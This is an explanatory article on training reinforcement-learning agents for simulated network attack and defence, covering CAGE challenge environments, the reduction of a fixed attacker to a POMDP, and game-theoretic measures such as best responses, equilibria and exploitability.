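# Independent reinforcement learning for cyber attack and defence, and the strategic interaction it can miss

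## Learning agents that attack and defend a simulated network

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and over many repetitions learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. Researchers now use this method to train some agents to break into computer networks and others to protect them. Defenders want the speed of an automated response because an intrusion can spread between machines in minutes, while the people watching for it work through mostly irrelevant alerts.

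Most of this work trains one side at a time. The opponent follows fixed rules, and the learner treats it as part of the network. Real attackers change their methods when a defence stops them, so a defender that scores well in training may have learned to beat only that opponent.

### A simulated intrusion

CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition for autonomous defenders, uses a small factory network. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) lists the network's 13 hosts, or individual computers. They are divided into three groups, called subnets, with firewalls between them. One subnet has five user machines, another has three enterprise servers and the defender's machine, and the third has an operational server and three operational hosts.

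The attacker starts with root access, meaning full control, on one user machine. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) breaks the attack into five steps. The attacker discovers which hosts share a subnet, scans one of them for the services it runs, exploits a weakness in a service to gain a foothold, escalates the foothold to root access, and disrupts the host. The most important target is the operational server.

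At each time step the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can do nothing or scan the whole network for suspicious activity (Monitor). The other 143 actions apply one of eleven measures to one of the 13 hosts: a close inspection (Analyse), eight kinds of decoy service, Remove and Restore. A decoy takes the defender one step to install and usually wastes at least two of the attacker's. Remove evicts an attacker who has only a foothold but fails against one who has reached root. Restore works in both cases but incurs a penalty. Escalation to root never fails in this simulator, so to avoid the penalty the defender has to find the foothold before the attacker escalates.

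The defender's reward at each step is

The defender loses 0.1 points for each host beyond the first that the attacker controls with root access, 1 point for each server the attacker controls with root access, 1 point for using Restore, and 10 points if the attacker disrupts the operational server.

The "− 1" leaves out the attacker's starting machine, which the defender cannot clean. The best possible score is zero. If the attacker holds root on two more user machines and one enterprise server, the defender loses 1.2 points per step. Restoring the server loses 1 point once but prevents the loss of 1 point on every later step that the server stays clean. Restoring a user machine takes ten clean steps to recover the points lost, unless it also cuts off the attacker's route to something more valuable.

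The defender has to make these choices without seeing the attacker. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) describes the later CAGE Challenge 4, in which a fast scan takes the attacker one step and raises an alert with probability 0.75, while a stealthy scan takes three steps and raises one with probability 0.25. Some alerts are false, and each alert appears only once in the defender's observations. Defensive actions also disturb the simulated users, because blocking traffic to a zone interrupts their work and a host cannot serve them while it is being restored.

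### From one decision-maker to two

The state, s, is a complete description of the network at one moment: who controls each host, which services run, where the decoys are. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 in the third term counts as 8.1.

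A Markov decision process (MDP) collects these pieces in a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R gives the reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An agent in an MDP sees the whole state.

No network defender does. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) therefore adds a set of observations, Ω, and a rule O(o | s, a) for the probability of each observation o. The agent can summarise what it has seen so far as a belief, b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After action a and observation o it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

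b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Suppose a defender thinks there is a 10% chance that an attacker is scanning a certain server. A fast scan raises an alert with probability 0.75, and we assume ordinary traffic does so with probability 0.10. If an alert arrives, the chance of a scan rises to 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.09), or about 45%. The figure of 0.75 holds only for fast scans, so the calculation depends on a guess about how the attacker behaves.

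*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither model includes a second agent with its own observations and choices. A partially observable stochastic game, which the paper calls a partially observable Markov game, does. Its tuple is (N, S, {Aᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}, {Ωᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, γ), where N is the set of players and each player i has its own actions, rewards and observations. The transition rule becomes P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), so the next state depends on all the players' actions. The best policy in a POMDP depends only on the environment, but a player's best policy in a game also depends on what the other players do, which is why game theorists look for equilibria.

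In *CyGym*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) built a simulator directly on this model. The defender sees each device's configuration but must discover whether the device is compromised, while the attacker sees which devices are compromised but must discover their configurations. Similarly, only the attacker knows which exploits it holds for zero-days, flaws that the defender does not yet know about, but both players know the probability distribution those exploits come from.

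A game is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other's loss (R₁ + R₂ = 0), and general-sum otherwise. Network defence is naturally general-sum, because a defender who restores a healthy server loses something while the attacker gains nothing. CyGym models this with workloads, which are ordinary computing jobs that reward the defender when they finish and that both attacks and countermeasures can interrupt. A researcher can still make the game zero-sum by giving the attacker the negative of the defender's reward. This simplifies the mathematics, but it also rewards the attacker for every precaution the defender takes.

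### How the agents learn

Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent compares the old estimate with what it has just found out, and moves part of the way towards the new figure:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and α sets the size of the move. Take an old estimate of −5, a reward of −1, a best next estimate of −2, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The new evidence points to −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8, so the estimate rises from −5 to −4.78. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, so that it goes on testing alternatives. A network has far too many states for a table of such numbers, and a deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q from the agent's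 observations, often with some form of memory for what it saw earlier.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, a neural network that turns observations into action probabilities. For each action it took, it estimates an advantage, A: how much better the return was than the return it expected from that situation. Training then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far one batch can push the policy. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by the old one. PPO maximises the average of

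min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a good action that had probability 0.20 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.24. The reason for the limit is that the batch came from the old policy and is a poor guide to a very different one. PPO was the most common algorithm among the CAGE 2 entries, and Kiely and colleagues found that agents built on other algorithms typically scored lower.

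Both methods learn from experience that the agent has already gathered. That experience helps only while the same action still has the same consequences.

### The simulators and their scripted opponents

The CAGE challenges run on CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021, *CybORG*) designed it so that the same agent could act in a fast simulation and on virtual machines. The simulation models each action as a set of preconditions and effects on the state, while the virtual machines run an actual command. They trained 21 attackers with a deep Q-network on a three-host network, and every one learned to take over the target in simulation. Each attacker then made ten attempts on virtual machines, and 139 of the 210 (66%) succeeded. Four attackers never succeeded. Another failure came from an agent that skipped a step needed to get round a firewall, probably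 because it had fitted its policy to a quirk of the simulated observations.

In CAGE 2, the learning defender faces scripted attackers. B-line has prior knowledge of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander, which lacks that knowledge, tries to gain root on every host in a subnet before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, to test whether a defender leaves a healthy network alone. Emerson and colleagues found bugs in the original CAGE 2 code that could have influenced what defenders learned: some decoys did not work as intended, only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty, and some intrusions never appeared in the defender's observations. They released a corrected version along with MiniCAGE, a reimplementation that runs up to about 1,000 times faster in parallel and also supports learning attackers.

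CAGE 4 replaces the single defender with a team of five, spread over seven zones of 4 to 16 hosts each. Its makers, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that they used a team because a single agent copes badly with a large enterprise network. The defenders' Restore action takes five steps and Remove takes three, while the attacker's exploit takes four. The standard attacker draws its next action from a fixed table of probabilities. For example, on a host where it has root, in a subnet it has not yet scanned, it looks for more hosts half the time and otherwise attacks or degrades the host's services. New attackers can also appear when a simulated user opens a phishing email, and one neighbouring network has no defender, so the attackers always have a base there.

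Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) describes CyberBattleSim, a simulator in which an attacker that already controls one machine learns to spread to others. A scripted defender detects infected machines with preset probabilities and wipes them. The fastest possible takeover of one toy network takes about 20 actions, while a person needs about 50 on a first attempt. On a similar benchmark network, Q-learning improved until it matched human players. The simulator represents vulnerabilities as abstract rules and runs no exploit code, which Microsoft presents partly as a safeguard against misuse. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) added defenders that learn.

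Cyberwheel, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, combines simulation with virtual machines, as CybORG does. Researchers can redefine the network, rewards and observations in configuration files. Experiments on it can still be small; *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) used a network with one router, three subnets and five hosts.

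### How far the field is from deployment

Companies already automate part of their response to intrusions, using human-written playbooks that isolate or wipe a machine when a known signature appears. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. Nobody can let an agent learn by making mistakes against live intrusions on a working network, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and small testbeds.

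The testbeds have produced some successes. Frazer-Nash's *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, a summary of British defence research, includes an end-to-end defence against a "real" attack on a "real" network (quotation marks in the original). Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) are at an earlier stage. In *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, they run authentic software on an emulated enterprise network, but they have so far tested only an intrusion detector there and leave learning defenders to future work. The detector caught nearly all of the data theft and movement between machines in the traffic it had trained on, but its performance collapsed when the mix of network protocols changed.

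Even in simulation, learned agents have not clearly beaten hand-written rules. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that its own team's entry was the best learned agent in the CAGE 4 competition and finished fifth, behind four heuristic entries.

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, drew on a workshop of 25 specialists to explain why good scores may not carry over to real networks. They attribute the problem partly to the simulated machines and partly to how designers turn a messy network into observations, actions and rewards. Most environments also give the defender one or more opponents with a fixed strategy, and if that strategy is simplistic or predictable, Hicks and colleagues expect the resulting defence to be brittle.

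## Treating the opponent as part of the environment

Q-learning and PPO do not model an opponent, so a researcher who wants to use them on a contest between two sides must first turn it into a problem with one decision-maker. The usual way is to fix the attacker's policy and treat the attacker as part of the network. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes the attackers in earlier work on autonomous defence as "fixed logic embedded within the environment". This step is mathematically valid only for some kinds of attacker.

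### From a game to a POMDP

Suppose an attacker tries to exploit a server in half of all steps, and each attempt succeeds 60% of the time without decoys and 10% of the time with them. The defender can ignore the attacker's choices and count how often the server is compromised, which is in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of steps without decoys and 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% with them. To the defender, decoys simply reduce a failure rate, and it can learn their value as it would learn the value of a more reliable disk. But if the attacker tried in 90% of steps, the same server would be compromised in 54% of steps without decoys and 9% with them.

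The general version needs a little notation. Let d be the defender's action, a the attacker's action and σ(a | s) the attacker's policy. Averaging the game's transitions and the defender's rewards over the attacker's actions gives

P̄(s′ | s, d) = Σₐ σ(a | s) P(s′ | s, d, a),

R̄(s, d) = Σₐ σ(a | s) R(s, d, a).

The attacker's action no longer appears on the left. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) proves that the learner faces an ordinary MDP if both players see the whole state and the opponent's policy depends only on that state. The learner then needs neither memory nor randomness, because at least one of its best policies always picks the same action in a given state.

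Most attackers remember some of what has happened. For example, an attacker might abandon a host after two failed exploits. A clean server then has a different future after one failed exploit than after two, so the server's current condition doesn't fully describe the situation. Zhu and Lin therefore add the opponent's memory to the state. If the opponent acts on the last K steps, the new state consists of the current network state and those K steps, with the oldest dropping out as each new one arrives.

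In a real network the attacker does not see the whole state either. It acts on its own memory, m, which holds the results of its scans, the exploits it has tried and its latest action. The defender cannot see m, so m joins s in the hidden state:

P̄(s′, m′ | s, m, d) = Σₐ σ(a | m) P(s′ | s, d, a) U(m′ | m, a, s′).

Here U is the probability that the attacker's next observation changes its memory from m to m′. The defender's observations depend on both s′ and m′, since the attacker's latest action may set off an alert. These rules do not change, so the defender faces an ordinary POMDP.

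*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) writes the probability of an episode as the probability of the initial state multiplied, for every step, by each player's observation probability, each player's policy and the transition rule. When the opponent's policy is fixed, its factor behaves exactly like the transition rule, and a learner that sees only its own observations and rewards does not need to separate the two.

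The same derivation works for the attacker. It fixes the defender's policy, averages over the defender's actions, and adds the defender's memory to the hidden state, along with the decoys and anything else the attacker cannot see. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) trains a defender with PPO and notes that its method could also compute an optimal attacker against a fixed defender. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) covers one-sided games, in which one player sees everything and only has to solve an MDP, while the other has a partial view and has to solve a POMDP.

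### When the reduction is exact

Averaging loses nothing if the opponent uses the same policy in every episode, because a policy that is optimal in the POMDP is then also optimal against that opponent in the game.

The reduction is also exact if the opponent's policy is drawn from a fixed distribution at the start of each episode. Zhu and Lin add the policy itself to the hidden state, where it stays fixed during the episode. In CAGE 2, for example, the attacker might be B-line or Meander with equal probability. The defender starts with a belief of 50% in each and revises it as alerts come in.

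An attacker that chooses once between B-line and Meander differs from one that tosses a coin at every step to decide which to act like. Early alerts help to identify which strategy the first attacker chose, and so to predict what it will do later, but they don't help to predict the second attacker's next coin toss. Zhu and Lin prove that the two attackers are equivalent in a game with a single state and memoryless policies, but not in general.

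The opponent may even change policy during an episode. *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (2024) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who switches between four policies with fixed probabilities. The learner sees the player's past moves but not the policy behind them. This is still a POMDP because the switching does not depend on the learner's actions.

Even an exact reduction to a single-agent problem can leave a very hard problem. The learner needs only K steps of memory against a single opponent with K steps of memory, but any fixed amount may be too little against a mixture of opponents, because an old observation can still be evidence about which opponent the learner faces. Zhu and Lin show that computing the best policy against a mixture is as hard as solving an infinite-horizon POMDP, and they use this result to build arbitrarily difficult single-agent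 environments.

### Three kinds of training called "independent"

Researchers speak of agents that learn independently in three different situations, and the reduction applies differently to each.

One way to treat the opponent as part of the environment is to train against a scripted opponent, so that the learner faces the same partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) throughout training. In *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Hammar and Stadler (2020) built a game on a four-node network in which the attacker wins by compromising a data server and the defender wins by detecting the attacker. They trained an attacker against a script that always strengthens the weakest defence, and a defender against a script that always builds up its strongest attack. The attackers' policies settled after about 500 of the 10,000 training iterations.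 The learned policies were mostly deterministic, and the defenders exploited the predictable script by protecting whatever it was likely to attack next.

In another arrangement, independent learning in the strict sense, the attacker and the defender learn at the same time, each from its own observations and rewards, without sharing their policies or updates. Between updates, each side faces a fixed POMDP, but every update by one side changes the other's POMDP. When Hammar and Stadler trained both sides at the same time, the policies converged in some scenarios and oscillated in others.

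The word can also refer to separate learners within one team of defenders, such as the five in CAGE 4. Such a team is usually modelled as a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents have their own observations and actions but share one reward. Masukawa and colleagues point out that in such models of network defence only the defenders are agents. The attacker's program, c, appears only in the transition rule, T(s′ | s, a, c). A paper on multi-agent defence may therefore describe five learners trained against an opponent that doesn't learn. Each defender still has to learn alongside teammates whose policies change during training, but they all share the same reward.

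Some studies combine these arrangements. In *Towards a Multi-Agent Simulation of Cyber-attackers and Cyber-defenders Battles*, Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) put two attackers and two defenders on a simulated company network. The attackers had to steal data from a database and plant spyware on a print server, which together took at least 16 actions. The attackers first learned by Q-learning against an inactive defence. When learning defenders joined, the attackers became less and less able to reach their goal. Soulé and colleagues call the model a Dec-POMDP, but it is a partially observable stochastic game because the two sides receive separate rewards.

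### The attacker's policy inside the defender's belief

After the reduction, the defender's rule for updating its belief becomes

b′(s′, m′) ∝ O(o | s′, m′) × Σ b(s, m) σ(a | m) P(s′ | s, d, a) U(m′ | m, a, s′),

where the sum runs over s, m and a. The attacker's policy, σ, is one of the factors. The defender therefore cannot turn alerts into probabilities without assuming something about how the attacker behaves. A neural network trained with PPO may never compute this formula, but it learns from episodes that σ helped to generate, so the same assumption enters through the training data.

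Suppose a defender starts with a 10% belief that an intruder is on a host. It assumes that an intruder sets off an alert in 60% of steps and that false alerts occur in 10% of steps when nobody is there. Three steps pass without an alert. The probability of an intruder is now

0.10 × 0.4³ / (0.10 × 0.4³ + 0.90 × 0.9³) = 0.0064 / 0.6625,

or about 1%. If the real attacker is stealthy and sets off alerts in only 15% of steps, the correct calculation is

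0.10 × 0.85³ / (0.10 × 0.85³ + 0.90 × 0.9³) = 0.0614 / 0.7175,

or about 8.6%. A defender that inspects any host with more than a 5% chance of an intruder would wrongly leave this one alone. Waiting makes the mistake worse. After ten quiet steps the defender's figure is about 0.003%, while the correct one is still 5.9%.

The wrong assumption also makes the defender read too much into an alert. An alert at the first step would have raised its belief that an intruder was present from 10% to 40%, when the correct figure was about 14%. The defender updates too far whether or not an alert appears, because it expects alerts to separate intruders from ordinary traffic much better than they do.

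### Uncertainty about the attacker and reactions by the attacker

The defender could have guarded against this mistake by allowing for both kinds of attacker. Suppose it splits the initial 10% equally between a noisy intruder and a stealthy one. After three quiet steps, it puts the probability of an intruder at 4.9%, with about nine-tenths of that on the stealthy type. This is lower than the 8.6% it would reach if it knew that any intruder was stealthy, but far better than the 1% it reaches by assuming that any intruder is noisy.

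A POMDP can represent any number of attacker types in this way, provided that the designer includes them. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, so a type that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever alerts arrive.

The equal split has to hold regardless of the defender's policy. Suppose instead that the attacker studies the defender before choosing an attack. If the defender ignores quiet hosts, every attacker has a reason to be stealthy, and the correct split is 0% noisy and 10% stealthy. If the defender switches to inspecting quiet hosts at random, a fast and noisy attack may become the better choice again. In a POMDP, the probability of the next state can depend on the current state and the defender's action, but not on the policy the defender is still choosing, so no single POMDP over the states of an episode can describe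 this attacker for every defender policy.

An attacker can react to the defender's actions without causing this problem. If it switches exploits whenever the defender blocks one, it is following a fixed rule, and the blocked exploit is part of its memory. Zhu and Lin make the same point about policies that appear to learn during a match, since a rule that maps everything seen so far to the next action is a single policy even if the behaviour changes. The reduction fails when the rule itself depends on the defender's policy, typically because the attacker has watched earlier episodes or trained against that defender.

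*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) defines such an attacker as a function from the defender's last m policies to the attacker's next policy. Because the attacker responds to the defender's policies, one should measure the defender's mistakes by policy regret instead of the standard measure, external regret. External regret compares the defender's results with those of the best fixed policy against the attacks that actually took place, whereas policy regret uses the attacks that the fixed policy would have provoked.

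Suppose the defender either follows up only on alerts or patrols the network at random, and the attacker is either noisy or stealthy. The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers for the defender's loss per episode.

| Defender's policy | Noisy attacker | Stealthy attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Follow up alerts only | 2 | 8 |
| Patrol at random | 5 | 4 |

The attacker wants the defender's loss to be as large as possible. If the defender patrols for 100 episodes, the attacker is noisy and the defender loses 500 points. Against those same attacks, a defender that only followed up alerts would have lost 200, so external regret is 300. But the attacker would have responded to that policy with stealthy attacks, and the defender would have lost 800. Patrolling was therefore the better policy, and its policy regret is zero. A defender trained in the POMDP built from those 100 episodes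 would learn to follow up alerts only. That policy would lose 2 points an episode in the POMDP, but 8 once the attacker adjusted.

Arora's own solution needs more than a POMDP. The algorithm separately estimates the environment's rules and the attacker's reaction, and it keeps each policy in place for a stretch of episodes. Arora proves that the average policy regret per episode then shrinks towards zero against attackers that remember a limited number of past policies and respond smoothly to small changes in them. No algorithm can guarantee this against an attacker with unlimited memory.

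Training a defender in a POMDP and then relying on it therefore involves three assumptions about the attacker:

- **It is fixed.** The attacker's policy, or the distribution it comes from, does not change over time.
- **It resembles the training opponents.** The attackers that the defender meets in use behave like those it met in training.
- **It does not react to the policy being trained.** Changing the defender's policy does not change the attacker's.

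These assumptions can fail separately. If criminals move to a new tool for reasons unrelated to a particular defender, the first assumption fails but not the third. If a simulated attacker is noisier than any real one, the second fails from the first day of use. If a person probes a deployed defender for weeks and then exploits patterns in its behaviour, the third fails, and probably the others do too.

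### Published models

Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, fully specify CAGE 2 as a POMDP. Each machine is in one of five intrusion states: unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised or under root control. The hidden state contains these values along with the decoys, the state of the services, the number of legitimate clients, the attacker's last action and the attacker's strategy. Because that strategy comes from a fixed distribution, P(π_A), the attacker can be treated as part of the environment without approximation. Hammar and colleagues also prove that an optimal deterministic defender strategy exists.

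Computing the belief exactly would require summing over every possible state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hammar and colleagues instead use a particle filter, which keeps a set of sample states, called particles, each with its own attacker strategy. At every step, the filter uses a simulator to move each particle forward, then resamples the set, favouring particles that fit the latest observation well. If the observations fit Meander better than B-line, the number of particles with the Meander strategy increases.

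The defender then plans by tree search. It simulates many possible futures from its current belief and chooses the action with the best estimated result. A causal graph, which records what can influence what, lets it skip useless actions, such as starting a decoy that is already running. Skipping them removes about 90–95% of the search tree.

Hammar and colleagues compared the method with CARDIFF-PPO, the best entry on the CAGE 2 leaderboard. Scores are averages over 100-step episodes, and a perfect score is zero.

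| Test | CARDIFF-PPO | Causal tree search (30 seconds per decision) |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | −13.69 | −13.32 |
| Meander | −17.16 | −16.05 |
| B-line or Meander, 50% each | −15.28 | −14.68 |
| B-line, with randomised network layout | −429 | −13.32 |

The differences in the first three rows are small, and some are not statistically significant. CARDIFF-PPO needed 2,000 minutes of training but then chose each action in about 0.0001 seconds, while the tree search needed no training but took seconds per decision. The last row shows a real advantage for planning during play when the network changes, but it provides little evidence about a change of attacker, because the attacker was still B-line. The method in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, which combines PPO with a particle filter, also beat CARDIFF-PPO. The paper leaves the full game between two adapting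 players to future work.

The approach remains common. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, introduce cyber defence as a zero-sum game and then model it as a POMDP, "treating the attacker as part of the environment dynamics". They want to let an operator change a trained defender's priorities without retraining it, for instance to favour keeping a database confidential. They trained the defender with PPO against a new scripted attacker, which switches at random between the hosts that count towards the CAGE score and three critical servers. *Ask the Expert* (2026) also uses a single-agent POMDP, with B-line and Meander as its attackers. Both studies use a fixed attacker for convenience, since their questions are about other parts of the defender's design.

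Backhaus, Bent and colleagues (2013), in *Cyber-Physical Security*, chose the same reduction, but because they wanted a plausible model of how people reason about an opponent. They simulated a small electricity line with a substation, a group of customers and a generator. An attacker who has taken over one of the generator's controls can use it to shift the voltage along the line. The defender controls the voltage at the substation and can change it by only one small step a minute.

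The attacker follows a script that Backhaus and colleagues call "drift-and-strike". It slowly moves the voltage in one direction, and an unsuspecting defender compensates until the defender's control is close to its limit. The attacker then swings the generator the other way. The customers' voltage leaves the permitted range, and the defender needs several minutes to bring it back.

Backhaus and colleagues call this scripted attacker level 0. A level-1 defender learns the best policy it can against the level-0 attacker, a level-2 attacker would learn against the level-1 defender, and so on. At each level the opponent is fixed and, in the study's words, "simply part of his environment". They trained only the level-1 defender. It is not told whether an attacker is present, so they gave it a running measure of whether the voltages at the generator and the substation move in the same direction.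 Opposite movements suggest an attacker, but the measure gains no information while the defender keeps its own control setting unchanged.

One defender trained without attacks, and another trained with the attacker present half the time. In a test where the attacker appeared after 50 minutes, the first defender followed the slow drift and was hit by the strikes. The second had learned to ignore slow drifts and kept the customers' voltage within range throughout the test.

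Backhaus and colleagues also varied how often the attacker appeared in training, from 1% of the time to always. Defenders that faced it less than 10% of the time did poorly, because they had seen too few attacks to learn the value of their actions. Results levelled off from 20% upwards, so all later defenders were trained at 20%, even for a grid under attack 1% of the time. A designer may have good reason to train on a different mix of situations from the one expected in use. But neither defender faced an attacker that had studied its policy, and a level-2 attacker could try to exploit the second defender's tendency to ignore slow drifts.

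### The case for the simpler model

The greatest advantage of a fixed opponent is that training takes relatively little computation. Mujtaba and colleagues trained each defender for 500,000 steps, or 2,500 games of 200 steps, using a standard PPO set-up with two small neural networks. A run of Hammar and Stadler's small game took about four hours on one graphics processor. Researchers can also tell whether training is working, because the environment stays the same and a rising score means that the defender is improving against that attacker. If both sides are learning, the score may rise only because the attacker has got worse.

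Fixing the attacker's strategy also allows stronger theoretical results. A finite POMDP with a fixed attacker has an optimal policy, and Hammar and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their tree search converges to optimal actions as search time grows. They could state this result without first deciding what counts as a solution to a game.

Many attacks also fit the assumptions reasonably well. A worm that runs the same code on every machine it reaches does not adapt to the defender's policy, and its author may never learn which defences stopped it. If defenders have good records of how such programs behave, they can include several in the training distribution and use the trained agent's belief to infer which one is present. The harder cases are attackers who choose their targets, watch how the defence responds and return with a different attack.

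Researchers who model the contest as a game still need the reduction. To find out how badly an adaptive attacker could hurt a given defender, they fix the defender's policy and train an attacker in the resulting POMDP. The trained attacker approximates a best response, a policy that does as well as possible against that one defender.

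## Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against one particular opponent. If that opponent can change its policy in response, the defender needs another standard for a good policy, and there are several in game theory. A game in which each side makes one decision is enough to show how these standards differ, and how training against a fixed attacker can produce a policy that fails to meet them.

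### The two-server game

A defender has two servers, A worth 3 points and B worth 1, and can guard only one of them. An attacker simultaneously picks one to attack. The attack fails if the defender is guarding that server. Otherwise the defender loses the server's value and the attacker gains it, so the game is zero-sum. The table gives the defender's loss.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
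| Guard A | 0 | 1 |
| Guard B | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the attacker attacks A with probability q. The defender loses 1 − q on average by guarding A and 3q by guarding B. The defender's best response is to guard A if q is above 1/4 and B if q is below 1/4. For example, if q is 1/2, the defender loses 0.5 on average by guarding A and 1.5 by guarding B.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender always guards A, the attacker does best by attacking B. The defender should then guard B, the attacker should switch to A, and the defender should return to guarding A. The players can avoid this cycle by using mixed strategies, in which each player chooses at random with set probabilities.

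Let the defender guard A with probability p. An attack on A then takes 3(1 − p) on average and an attack on B takes p. An attacker who knows p picks whichever is larger, so the defender's worst-case loss is smallest where the two are equal:

3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4.

The attacker can reason in the same way about the defender's two options:

1 − q = 3q, which gives q = 1/4.

With these probabilities, the defender's expected loss is 0.75. The loss stays the same if the attacker alone switches to always using either attack, or if the defender alone switches to always using either guard. Neither side can gain by changing only its own policy, so the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium.

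The attacker attacks the less valuable server three times out of four, because the defender usually leaves it unguarded. If servers A and B are worth a and b, the defender guards A with probability a/(a + b), the attacker attacks A with probability b/(a + b), and the expected loss is ab/(a + b). If A's value rises from 3 to 9 while B's stays at 1, the defender guards A 90% of the time and the attacker attacks it only 10% of the time. Each side's probabilities make the other side indifferent between the two servers.

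The value of the game is 0.75. Without randomising, the defender can at best limit its loss to 1, by always guarding A, and the attacker cannot guarantee any gain. By randomising, the defender can limit its expected loss to 0.75, and the attacker can guarantee an expected gain of 0.75. These amounts match because of a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928, which Conitzer (2016) sets out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. In every finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest expected payoff that one side can guarantee by randomising equals the lowest to which the other can hold it. Linear programming can find the equilibrium quickly from the full table of payoffs, but a network game has far too many policies to list, so researchers have to approximate its equilibrium.

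The two-server game is a small case of a model that security agencies have used. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) defines a security game by a set of targets, a limited number of defensive resources, and each player's payoffs for each target when a resource covers it and when none does. Los Angeles airport used such a model to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service used one to assign marshals to flights.

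### Measuring exploitability

Exploitability is how much worse than the game value a policy does against its worst-case opponent. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, call a policy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. In the two-server game, a defender who guards A with probability p has exploitability

max(3(1 − p), p) − 0.75.

| Probability of guarding A | Loss if the attacker picks A | Loss if the attacker picks B | Exploitability |
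|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Guarding A too often hurts the defender much less than guarding it too rarely. A defender restricted to fixed choices should therefore always guard A, which leaves it only 0.25 worse off than at the equilibrium.

Papers that report one figure for a pair of policies use different formulas. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) takes the larger of the two gains that the players could make by switching. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to opponents in poker, describes NashConv, which adds the two players' exploitabilities. If both sides of the two-server game toss fair coins, the defender loses 1 point on average. The defender could save 0.5 by always guarding A, and the attacker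 could gain 0.5 by always attacking A, so the pair scores 0.5 by the first formula and 1 by the second.

### Two ways to train an exploitable defender

Suppose a defender learns the two-server game by reinforcement learning against a scripted attacker that always attacks B. It soon learns to guard B, which loses nothing and gives it a perfect training score. If the attacker then switches to A, the defender loses 3 points every time. An untrained defender that guarded a server at random would lose only 1.5 points on average.

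Replacing the scripted attacker with the strongest possible fixed opponent can still leave the defender playing badly against other attackers. That opponent is the equilibrium attacker, which attacks A a quarter of the time. The defender loses exactly 0.75 on average whether it guards A, guards B or mixes the two, so its rewards contain no information about which mixture to choose. It may settle on always guarding B because of a few lucky early rounds. Its average score against this attacker will then be the same as the equilibrium defender's, but its exploitability will be 2.25.

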